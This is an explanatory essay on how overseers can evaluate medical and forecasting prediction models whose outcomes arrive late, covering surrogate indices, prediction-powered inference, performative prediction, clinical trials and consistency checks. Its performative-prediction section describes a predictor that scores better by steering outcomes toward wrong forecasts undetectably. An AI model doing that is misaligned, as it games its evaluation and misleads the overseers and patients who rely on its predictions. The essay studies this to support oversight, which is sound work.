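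*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. First, within the new trial, who gets the treatment must be unrelated to how patients would otherwise have fared, given their baseline characteristics. Randomisation ensures this. Second, Prentice's condition must hold for the whole set of early measurements, given the same baseline characteristics. Third, people with the same measurements and characteristics must face the same risk in the old data as in the new trial. This last assumption is doubtful in psychosis research, where the Melbourne cohort's transition rate fell from 22% to 11% as recruitment changed. If an old index overstated every patient's risk by the same proportion, it would exaggerate the treatment's effect but still get the direction right. If the proportion varied between patients, the index could get the direction wrong.

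Most tests of surrogate indices come from business. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used Netflix experiments with 1,098 test arms to check whether an index built from 14 days of data would lead to the same statistical conclusions as the effects measured on day 63. It did so about 95% of the time. That figure may overstate the index's reliability, because the two analyses easily agree when a change has no detectable effect on either date. Among the changes that had a significant benefit on day 63, the index identified 79% in one comparison and 65% in another.

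*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index of early measurements with a company's actual revenue after 18 months. With more than a month of data, the index and the actual revenue gave indistinguishable estimates of the average effect. Choosing whom to target directly from revenue in the first one to six months, without the index, did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach. The weights given to early measurements therefore matter, and researchers can learn them only from people whose late outcomes they already know. A company may have many thousands of such customers, while PRONIA had 26 transitions.

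People may call an estimate a "surrogate index" without having done this work. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), people in industry also use the term for any calculation that turns short-run effects into a long-run estimate, even multiplying the short-run effect by a conversion factor.

An overseer who graded an AI model's predictions against each patient's index at six months would penalise a model that is more accurate than the index, because the index is itself a prediction. Grading against an expert panel's labels likewise penalises a model that is more accurate than the panel.

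### A benefit that appeared after three months

Choosing when to take the early measurement is also difficult. *A large trial of genotype-guided antidepressant prescribing finds no early benefit* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors received advice based on patients' genes about which SSRI (a common type of antidepressant) to prescribe and at what dose. The advice did not come from AI, but software that recommended drugs would raise the same problem.

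*Genotype-Guided Antidepressant Prescribing for Patients With Depression* (Blake, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 1,460 patients. The main analysis covered the 692 whose genes indicated a different drug or dose. After three months, depression scores had fallen by an average of 4.3 points in the group with genetic advice and 4.0 points in the group with usual care, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.68). After six months, 153 of 317 patients (48.3%) in the genetic-advice group were in remission, compared with 122 of 310 (39.4%) in the usual-care group.

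An overseer who used the three-month scores as a surrogate would have concluded that the advice was useless. A surrogate index would probably not have helped much, because the two groups also had similar side effects at three months, and scores on a second depression questionnaire were only slightly better in the group with advice.

The six-month result is not conclusive, however. The trial's primary outcome was the three-month score, and remission at six months was one of several secondary outcomes. The difference in remission had a p-value of 0.02 and a 95% interval of about 1 to 17 percentage points. The three-month result is an average score, while the six-month result is the share of patients below a threshold, so the extra three months may not fully explain why the results differ. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which took part in the trial, notes that doctors were free to ignore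 the advice, which could have weakened any effect at both dates.

An earlier trial of genetic testing among US veterans, PRIME Care, had nearly the opposite pattern. PsyPost's *Genetic testing might help doctors avoid antidepressants with negative interactions* reports that the benefit was clearest at 8 and 12 weeks and then narrowed. According to Physician's Weekly, remission was 2.8 percentage points more common with testing over the full 24 weeks, but at week 24 the difference was 1.5 points and no longer significant. A three-month measurement would have overstated the six-month benefit in PRIME Care and understated it in the other trial, even though both tested much the same idea.

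### Correcting predictions with known outcomes

Another way to use incomplete outcomes is to let a model's predictions fill the gaps and then correct them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this without assuming that the model is any good. Imagine that a group of clinics has a model's predictions for 5,000 patients and wants to know how many will become psychotic within three years. The average predicted risk is 24%. The clinics find out what happened to another 300 patients from the same population, counting 1 for psychosis and 0 for none, and subtract each patient's predicted risk from the outcome. The average of these errors is −5 percentage points. Then

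estimated rate = average prediction + average error = 24% − 5 points = 19%

(Angelopoulos and colleagues define the error with the opposite sign and subtract it, which gives the same answer.) If the model overestimates risk in the 5,000, it should overestimate it by about the same amount in the 300, so the correction removes the bias. With 300 outcomes, the correction's margin of error would be about 4 points, so the overseer would also learn that the model overestimates the average risk by between 1 and 9 points, but not which patients it is wrong about.

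The estimate is only as precise as the correction allows. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / 300 + variance of the predictions / 5,000)

If the clinics ignored the model and used only the 300 outcomes, an estimated rate of 19% would have a margin of error of 4.4 points. A model that explains 13% of the variation in outcomes and is wrong only in its average level would reduce the margin to 4.2 points. A model that explained 60% of the variation would reduce it to 2.9 points. Current psychosis models would therefore add little precision to the estimate.

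A bad model can even make the estimate less precise. If the predictions were overconfident, with a standard deviation of 30 points but the same covariance with the outcomes as before, the margin would widen to 5.2 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the model. The method uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. For the overconfident model, that weight would be about 0.2, which would bring the margin back to about 4.4 points.

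Researchers now use the same approach to evaluate AI systems' writing, with a cheap automatic metric as the prediction and a human rating as the outcome. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased even if the metric is biased.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method needs complete baseline data for everyone, since the model cannot make a prediction without it. The model also must not have trained on the 300 patients, or its errors on them will look too small and the correction will be too weak. When no separately trained model exists, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses cross-validation on the patients with known outcomes.

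The most important requirement is that the 300 be a random sample of the patients the estimate is about. The patients whose outcomes arrive first are not a random sample. One year into a three-year study, perhaps 600 of the 5,000 have become psychotic and nobody else's outcome is settled yet, so every known outcome is a 1. If the model gave these 600 people an average risk of 40%, their average error is +60 points, and the formula estimates the rate as 24% + 60 points = 84%.

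Better statistics cannot fix this. If a clinic deliberately follows more of its older patients, it can weight each patient by the inverse of their chance of selection, as with dropouts. But when the chance of knowing an outcome depends on the outcome itself, Song and colleagues found that every method they tried was biased, including the simple average of the known outcomes. To avoid this bias, the clinics would have to pick 300 patients at random at the start and trace all of them for three years. Prediction-powered inference saves the work of tracing the other patients but does not shorten the wait. It is better suited to cases where experts could check any one answer but not all of them.

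### Short-range records and distant forecasts

Forecasts of world events have the same problem with early answers. In 2026, the question "Will this happen by 2040?" can resolve as yes but usually not as no. So an overseer deciding whether to trust a forecaster about 2040 tends to look at the forecaster's record on questions that resolved within weeks or months. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lists this as one approach to long-term forecasting. The approach works only if good calibration on near-term questions carries over to distant ones.

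AI systems now have good records on short-range forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals' team won by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points, so either side could still be meaningfully better. Individual professionals took the top four places in the combined ranking. The previous round's questions, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, all resolved between January and May 2026. A typical one asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

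The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another benchmark in July 2026. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. The institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, which is not how they normally work. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its criticism is fair.

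Its second objection matters more for distant questions. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line*, a critique from August 2026, calculated that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they could see, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying a market is a sensible way to predict next month, but many questions about 2040 have no good market to copy.

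Prentice's condition makes the difficulty precise if we treat the short-range record as the surrogate and accuracy on distant questions as the outcome. It requires that, once we know the record, knowing whether the forecaster is a person or an AI system tells us nothing more about long-range accuracy. The condition probably fails if the AI system earned its record by following markets and recent news, while the person earned the same record by understanding the subject.

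There is little direct evidence on whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasting. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to score. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) had better data, from forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues say that the specialists could distinguish cases of proliferation from other cases up to 25 years ahead. Some long-range skill therefore exists, at least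 for things that change slowly, which the researchers chose to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. But the study compared specialists with generalists, so it doesn't show that a good short-range record would have identified the best long-range forecasters.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closer to testing this. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI and climate, forecast both near-term events and threats to humanity over the coming decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Over those three years, the superforecasters, who had proven forecasting records, were about as accurate as the specialists, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public.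 Both groups underestimated progress in AI.

It is too early to know which of the tournament's participants were right about the later decades, and their short-range accuracy doesn't help to choose between their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and the probability they gave to an existential catastrophe. Simple extrapolation of past trends also did well, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster could score well on such questions by expecting little to change, but the same approach would give the wrong answer to a distant question where the trend breaks.

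No language model is old enough to have a ten-year forecasting record. An overseer can still check today whether a model's long-term forecasts contradict its short-term ones. They do if, for example, the model gives a patient a lower risk of psychosis within three years than within one.

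## Randomised trials of decisions guided by a model

Comparing a model's predictions with patients' later outcomes is a fair test only if nobody acts on the predictions. If a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 30% risk of psychosis without treatment, and the clinic then gives them all a therapy that halves the risk, only about 15 will develop psychosis, and the predicted risks will look twice as high as they should have been.

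The same mechanism can hide a bad model's errors. Suppose a model gives a group of intensive-care patients a 5% chance of survival, when treatment would save 40% of them. If their doctors believe the model and withdraw treatment, almost all of them die and the model looks accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine oxygenates the patient's blood. A hospital might withhold ECMO from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which could exclude people who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival might then worsen because they no longer receive ECMO, and if the technology improved enough to help them, the hospital would not find out.

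Even a correct prediction can stop doctors from learning. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that acting on a prediction sometimes changes only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, she might have died anyway, but they can't learn from her death whether the treatment would have worked.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank judges that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default likelier still. Developers normally look for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed population with D(θ), the population that results when people act on model θ. The quantity to minimise is then

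performative risk of θ = average error of θ on D(θ)

Retraining a model on recent outcomes, the usual remedy for drift, can therefore fail. Suppose the clinic treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. In the first year the model predicts 30%, the clinic treats, and 15% fall ill. After retraining on these outcomes, the model predicts 15%, so in the second year the clinic doesn't treat and 30% fall ill. The next retraining brings the prediction back to 30%, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the population. A treatment threshold violates that condition, because lowering a predicted risk from 21% to 19% can double the number of people who fall ill.

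A model can also score well by making outcomes more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, or finding existing patterns, from steering, or pushing people towards the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin toss. To put numbers on it, suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is exactly right, because the chance of heads is then 70% + 5% = 75%, and its expected Brier score is 0.188. A forecast of 83% is wrong, because the true chance is only about 77%, but it gets a better score of 0.183 by making the toss less uncertain. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can shape outcomes while no efficient statistical test can distinguish its predictions from the truth.

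### When a rising AUC means harm

Hospitals often monitor a model by checking whether its AUC has fallen since they started using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can do well on this check because it harms patients.

In their example, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the people it doesn't help and leaves out the people it does. Here are some invented figures for 200 patients:

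| Policy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.65 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.75 |

The new policy leads to 20 more deaths within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups' fates are now further apart.

A model's AUC can also fall because acting on its predictions helped patients. Suppose a clinic has treated none of its patients at high risk of psychosis. It then starts to treat 100 patients with a 30% risk, which lowers their risk to 15%, and still does not treat another 100 with a 5% risk. The model's AUC drops from 0.72 to 0.64. A hospital that automatically withdrew any model whose AUC fell would withdraw this one.

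Calibration is no more reliable a guide. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, then its use either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. In the psychosis example, the model would still be calibrated after deployment only if 30% of the treated patients fell ill, which would mean the therapy had no effect.

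These proofs cover a simple case, with one yes/no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Real clinics treat some patients and not others, and their patients change for reasons unrelated to the model. A fall in AUC might therefore mean that the model is helping or just that the patients have changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give rules for telling benefit from harm using the old policy and the change in AUC, but they recommend them only for checking afterwards whether a hospital that skipped a proper evaluation harmed anyone.

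### Risk under a named policy

"This patient has a 30% risk of psychosis" is an incomplete statement if treatment can change the risk. A complete statement would give the risk under each treatment policy, such as "30% if we refer her back to her GP, and 15% if we offer her six months of therapy". She can follow only one of these policies, so her outcome can't test both predictions.

A model trained on old records usually predicts risk under the treatments that the patients in those records received. PRONIA's patients, for instance, received the care their own clinics chose, and some took antipsychotics. The model's risk estimates might be too low for a clinic that offers less treatment, or too high for one that offers more.

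Estimating risk under a policy that the earlier patients didn't follow is harder. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, it requires either large randomised trials with detailed baseline data or ordinary records in which researchers have measured everything that affected both treatment and outcome. Researchers using ordinary records can rarely assume that they have measured everything. For example, if psychiatrists offered therapy mainly to the patients who worried them most, those patients may do worse than the others even if the therapy works.

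*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that a model's earlier predictions influenced, as a partial remedy for models that learn from the consequences of their own predictions. Researchers could also study patients whom doctors treated despite a poor predicted outcome, but those patients' survival would be weak evidence about other patients with poor predictions, because the doctors probably had some reason for hope in the cases they treated. The comparison would be fair if chance had decided which patients got the treatment.

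### What a trial randomises

In a trial of a prediction model, researchers usually randomise whether clinicians see its predictions before deciding what to do. The researchers then compare average outcomes in the two groups, counting everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not the clinician acted on the predictions. This estimates the effect of a policy of treating patients with the model's help, compared with usual care.

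When a trial randomises individual patients, a doctor who learns something from the model's advice about one patient may apply it to another in the control group. This makes the two groups more alike and hides some of the model's benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster trial, which randomises clinicians or clinics. A variant is the stepped-wedge trial, in which every clinic starts with usual care and switches to the model at a randomly chosen time. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes one for a model that identifies suicide risk among mental health patients in three large US health systems. In usual care there, a patient who denies suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire may get no further assessment, so the model could find people whom the questionnaire misses. Because more clinics use the model later in a stepped-wedge trial,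 the analysis has to separate the model's effect from anything else that changed over time.

A successful trial shows that the guided policy did better than the alternative, but not that any particular prediction was true, or even that the model can predict. Suppose 1,000 patients have an average risk of 20%, a therapy halves anyone's risk, and the clinics currently offer it to nobody. A program that picked half of the patients at random for the therapy would reduce the number who fall ill from 200 to 150. A large enough trial would find a clear benefit, even though the program's AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. To test whether a model chooses patients well, researchers could give both groups the same number of therapy places, with clinicians choosing the patients in one group and the model choosing them in the other.

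A trial can still test the predictions if the researchers also record them for the control group but keep them hidden. The model doesn't influence these patients' care, so their outcomes show whether the predicted risks are right under usual care. If the model is meant to predict risk under therapy, the researchers need a group in which therapy was offered at random.

### PETRUSHKA

PETRUSHKA is a University of Oxford tool that helps doctors and patients choose an antidepressant. The university (2026) describes the tool's trial as the first demonstration that a clinical prediction tool works in mental health. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) explains how PETRUSHKA works.

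The developers used the records of 187,757 patients in England who took fluoxetine (Prozac) to predict how severe a person's symptoms would be after eight weeks on that drug. They then used individual data on about 40,000 participants in 130 drug trials to estimate how much better or worse the same person would do on each alternative:

predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine

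The tool also predicts how likely the patient is to stop taking each drug and to have various side effects. Symptoms, stopping and side effects each count for a third of a drug's overall rating. The patient says which side effects would bother her most, and the tool weights the side effects within their third accordingly. It shows the three drugs with the highest ratings, and she and her doctor choose.

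Following up a patient cannot directly verify such a ranking for her, because she takes one drug and never learns how she would have done on the others. The developers had tested the prediction models only by cross-validation on the data used to build them. A trial can avoid both problems by testing whether people who choose with the tool do better on average than people who choose without it.

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, JAMA, March 2026) reports a trial that randomised 540 adults with depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK, 271 to the decision-support tool and 269 to usual care. The main outcome, analysed for 493 people, was whether they had stopped taking the prescribed antidepressant, for any reason, by week 8.

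| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care | Adjusted comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the drug by week 8 | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | Relative risk 0.62 (0.44 to 0.88) |
| Stopped because of side effects | 22 of 241 (9%) | 39 of 252 (16%) | Relative risk 0.59 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Depression score at week 24 (0–27) | 7.1 | 9.2 | −1.92 points (−3.06 to −0.78) |
| Anxiety score at week 24 (0–21) | 4.6 | 5.8 | −1.39 points (−2.26 to −0.52) |

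The tool therefore kept about one more patient in ten on the original drug. This is decent evidence that it affected behaviour, but staying on a drug is only an indirect measure of getting better. In the HCPLive interview *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani defends the measure by arguing that someone who stays on a drug for two months can probably tolerate it and may be benefiting. Depression and anxiety scores did not differ significantly between the groups at week 8, and a difference appeared only at week 24.

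That later difference is the weakest part of the evidence. The depression scores at week 24 came from patients who knew whether the tool had helped to choose their drug. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that assessors who did not know found no significant difference in symptoms at either 8 or 24 weeks. Each group also had only 129 depression scores, so more than half of the randomised patients were missing. If the tool made no difference to the missing patients, the average benefit across all randomised patients would be about 0.9 points. If the missing patients in the tool group did about 1.8 points worse than those in usual care, there would be no average benefit. Cipriani and colleagues acknowledge that the missing data and the lack of blinding limit the validity of their results.

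The tool seemed to help in primary care but not in psychiatry. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that 36 of 226 primary-care patients (16%) stopped their drug in the tool group, compared with 66 of 234 (28%) in usual care, and that there was no significant difference among psychiatrists' patients. Cipriani and colleagues and Gregory Simon, who wrote JAMA's editorial, suggest that psychiatrists know more about antidepressants and so have less to gain. They may be right, but the trial had far too few psychiatric patients to show whether the tool helps psychiatrists. Subtracting the primary-care figures from the totals leaves only 33, with 5 of 15 stopping their drug in the tool group and 3 of 18 in usual care.

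### Preferences or predictions

Patients in the tool group received predictions and also had a structured conversation about which side effects they wanted to avoid. People who have helped to choose a drug may be more willing to keep taking it, whatever method was used to choose it. Cipriani told HCPLive that the trial could not separate these explanations.

The tool's design suggests that individual prediction played a limited part. To predict whether someone will stop taking a drug, it starts with that person's chance of stopping fluoxetine and applies a fixed odds ratio for each alternative, so the drugs rank in the same order for every patient. The ranking for any single side effect is also the same for everyone. If mirtazapine carries a higher risk of weight gain than sertraline for one patient, it does for all of them. Before the patient states any preferences, only the predicted effect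 on symptoms can change the order from one patient to another. The developers also accepted individual models of side effects with an AUC as low as 0.55, barely better than guessing.

Stopping because of side effects accounts for about 6 of the 10 percentage points between the groups, as one would expect if patients had mainly avoided the side effects they minded most.

A third explanation is that the tool recommended better drugs to nearly everyone. According to Psychiatric News Alert, 81% of the tool group received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while 52% of the usual-care group received sertraline. If those three drugs suit most patients better than sertraline, recommending them to every patient might have worked as well as using the tool.

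A factorial trial could separate some of these effects by randomising patients to get the predictions, the conversation about preferences, both or neither. Cipriani says that this would need a much larger sample. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it, so if predictions and preferences each contributed half of the benefit, detecting either one alone would take roughly four times as many. To test the third explanation, researchers could add a group in which doctors prescribe from a fixed list of the drugs that do best on average. Cipriani's team is planning a double-blind study to find out whether asking about preferences produces the benefit.

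The distinction may not matter much to a patient choosing a drug today, since the intervention as a whole seems to help people stay on treatment. But it matters to an overseer deciding whether to trust the tool's predictions, because the trial would probably have had a similar result even if many of those predictions had been wrong.

### The Vanderbilt suicide alert

Some trials measure what clinicians do instead of what happens to patients. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a model uses medical records to estimate each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran it on 77,973 patients without showing clinicians its predictions. They found that it performed well outside psychiatric settings but warned that it needed recalibration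 before use in new settings.

In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) then tested two ways of showing the model's warnings to clinicians in neurology clinics, which do not routinely screen everyone for suicide risk. The model flagged 596 of 7,732 appointments, all with a predicted risk of at least 2%. For about half of these, chosen at random, an alert popped up on the clinician's screen. For the rest, a note of elevated risk appeared in the panel that summarises the patient's record, where it was easy to overlook.

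Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 of 289 appointments with the pop-up (42%) and 12 of 307 without it (4%). They documented an assessment in 22% of appointments with the pop-up and 4% of those without it, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier. The model had flagged every patient in both groups, so the trial tested the alert's format and not the model. A pop-up shown for randomly chosen patients might have prompted just as many assessments.

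The model probably overestimated risk in these clinics by a wide margin, even though the trial succeeded on its primary outcome. The average predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days was about 3.4% in one group and 3.3% in the other, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The researchers found none, and no recorded suicidal thoughts either. The assessments can't explain this difference, since clinicians chose to make them in fewer than a quarter of the appointments. The researchers relied on medical records and may have missed some attempts, but they would have had to miss nearly all of them for the predictions to be right.

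Walsh and colleagues state that their trial was too small to detect a change in suicide attempts and call for a larger one. If 0.5% of flagged patients attempted suicide within 30 days and the alert halved that rate, a trial would need about 9,400 flagged appointments per group. At the rate of the original trial, these clinics would take almost 16 years to supply them.

### How many patients a trial needs

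Trials usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who have the outcome in the two groups. Suppose 18% of patients at clinical high risk become psychotic under usual care and 12% do so when clinicians use a model. Then

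n = 7.85 × (0.148 + 0.106) / 0.0036 ≈ 550

If a quarter of patients drop out, each group needs about 740. This is already a large trial by the standards of psychosis research.

But the calculation assumes that the model changes outcomes across the whole group. The model and the clinician will often recommend the same thing, and then the patient's group makes no difference. Suppose they disagree on a fifth of patients, and following the model lowers the risk in those patients from 18% to 12%. If the other patients also have an 18% risk, the rate in the whole model group falls only to 16.8%. Detecting a difference of 1.2 percentage points takes about 15,700 patients per group, or over 31,000 in all.

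A trial can need fewer patients if it randomises only the cases where the clinician's decision differs from the model's. Each clinician records a decision before anyone sees the model's. If the two match, the patient gets the agreed care and is left out of the comparison. If they differ, the clinic follows one of the two at random. The trial again needs 550 patients per group, or 1,100 disagreements, which would mean recruiting about 5,500 patients. That is less than a fifth of the number needed to randomise everyone, but still more than twice as many as the AMP SCZ programme enrolled.

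Cases where only the model recommends therapy need a separate analysis from cases where only the clinician does. Both analyses compare therapy with no therapy, but following the model means giving therapy only in the first. If the therapy helps everyone a little, following the model will lead to better outcomes in the first group and worse outcomes in the second, and neither result will show whether the model or the clinician is better at choosing patients. Combining the groups could also hide the fact that a model is dangerous when it advises against therapy, if it is good at finding people who need it. Each group needs enough patients for its own analysis.

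The effect is even smaller when clinicians ignore the advice. If they followed it in only 42% of disagreements, the share who acted on Vanderbilt's pop-up, the expected difference would fall from 6 percentage points to 2.5, and the trial would need about 3,400 patients per group. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by randomising the treatment decision itself instead of access to the advice, but the trial is then somewhat less realistic, because clinicians in ordinary practice are free to disagree.

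Cluster trials need more patients as well, because people at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per clinic, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation, a measure of how similar outcomes are within a clinic. With 20 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so a trial that would have needed 550 patients needs about 1,070.

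### AI-guided prevention of psychosis

A German trial called CARE is testing the approach on people at increased risk of psychosis. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer-assisted Risk Evaluation in the Early Detection of Psychotic Disorders (CARE)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 260 patients aged 16 to 40. A device called pronia.ai predicts each patient's risk of developing psychosis and how well they will be functioning after 12 months. University Hospital Würzburg's *Grant-Funded Projects Psychoses* lists the device's inputs as interviews, cognitive tests and brain scans. Patients and therapists use a non-binding risk profile to choose between 16 and 24 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy over six months.

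Patients in the control group get none of this and go back to their previous doctors, who decide on any further tests or treatment. Center for Life Ethics' *CARE* notes that Germany has hardly any specialised services for detecting or preventing psychosis early, so many of these patients may receive little preventive therapy.

CARE therefore compares a package of extra tests, AI predictions and specialised therapy with ordinary care. If fewer people who receive the package become psychotic, the therapy alone may be the reason. The predictions are mainly used to adjust the number of sessions. Testing whether that helps would require a third group that received the same therapy without the predictions, with a fixed number of sessions for everyone, perhaps 20. CARE's comparison is still the right one for a health service deciding whether to buy the whole package.

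The trial is also small for measuring an effect on transition. With 130 patients per group and no dropouts, it would have only about a 27% chance of detecting a fall in transitions from 18% to 12%. It would have 80% power only if the package cut transitions from 18% to about 7%. A non-significant result would therefore be weak evidence against the approach. The trial has stopped recruiting, and the project was due to end in December 2025, but the trial's results do not seem to be out yet.

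### Ethics and delay

A randomised trial is easiest to justify when informed clinicians are unsure which policy is better, a condition called equipoise. As the radiotherapy example shows, past accuracy alone doesn't settle that question, so it can be reasonable to run a trial even of a model with a high AUC. But if the trial randomises cases where the clinician's decision differs from the model's output, a patient may be assigned to go without therapy that the clinician is convinced they need. Researchers could avoid this by randomising only patients whom the model flags and the clinician would not have treated, so that no patient loses therapy the clinician would have given. However, such a trial cannot show whether it is safe to withhold therapy when the model does not flag a patient.

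Testing matters more when a model advises against treatment, because following the advice can hide its mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that treatment would be futile, doctors who follow it will withhold treatment and see the deaths it predicted. One way to detect such mistakes is to offer treatment to a random share of patients with poor predictions, as long as they or their families want it and doctors think it might help.

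Asking for consent can interfere with the experiment. Walsh and colleagues obtained a waiver of patient consent from their ethics board because a conversation about a suicide study could itself have prompted the clinician to assess the patient's risk. Every flagged patient's clinician could see the warning in one of two forms, so the researchers did not conceal a known risk from anyone. That design was defensible, but it left the trial without a randomised group that had no warning. The researchers could only compare the warnings with no warning by using data from the previous year, when other things may also have been different.

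Trials are slow too. PETRUSHKA's main outcome took eight weeks to measure, but more than three years passed between the first patient's screening in November 2022 and publication in March 2026. A psychosis trial that began recruiting in January 2027, took two years to enrol its patients and followed each for two years would finish in January 2031. Until then, an overseer might grant the model permissions in stages, starting with advice that does little harm if it is wrong.

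By 2031 the developer may also have replaced the model. The trial's result is a reliable guide to the new model only if that model changes clinicians' decisions in much the same way as the old one did.

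## Consistency checks and agreement between models

A psychosis trial that starts in 2027 may not report until 2031, but an overseer can catch some errors before then by checking whether a model's answers contradict each other. If a model estimates a patient's risk of psychosis at 30% within 12 months and 24% within 24 months, at least one of those figures is wrong, whether or not the patient develops psychosis.

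*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this idea into a general method. The overseer chooses a set of questions whose correct answers must obey a known rule, asks the model each one separately, and checks whether the answers break the rule. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which.

### Chess and forecasting

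Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and no human expert can reliably correct those ratings. But even a beginner knows that if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's ratings before and after rotating or reflecting each one. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In another test, on a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but put Black's chance at 0% after that move.

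Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the failures by only a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. An overseer who tries a few hundred random cases and finds no violations has therefore learned little about rare violations.

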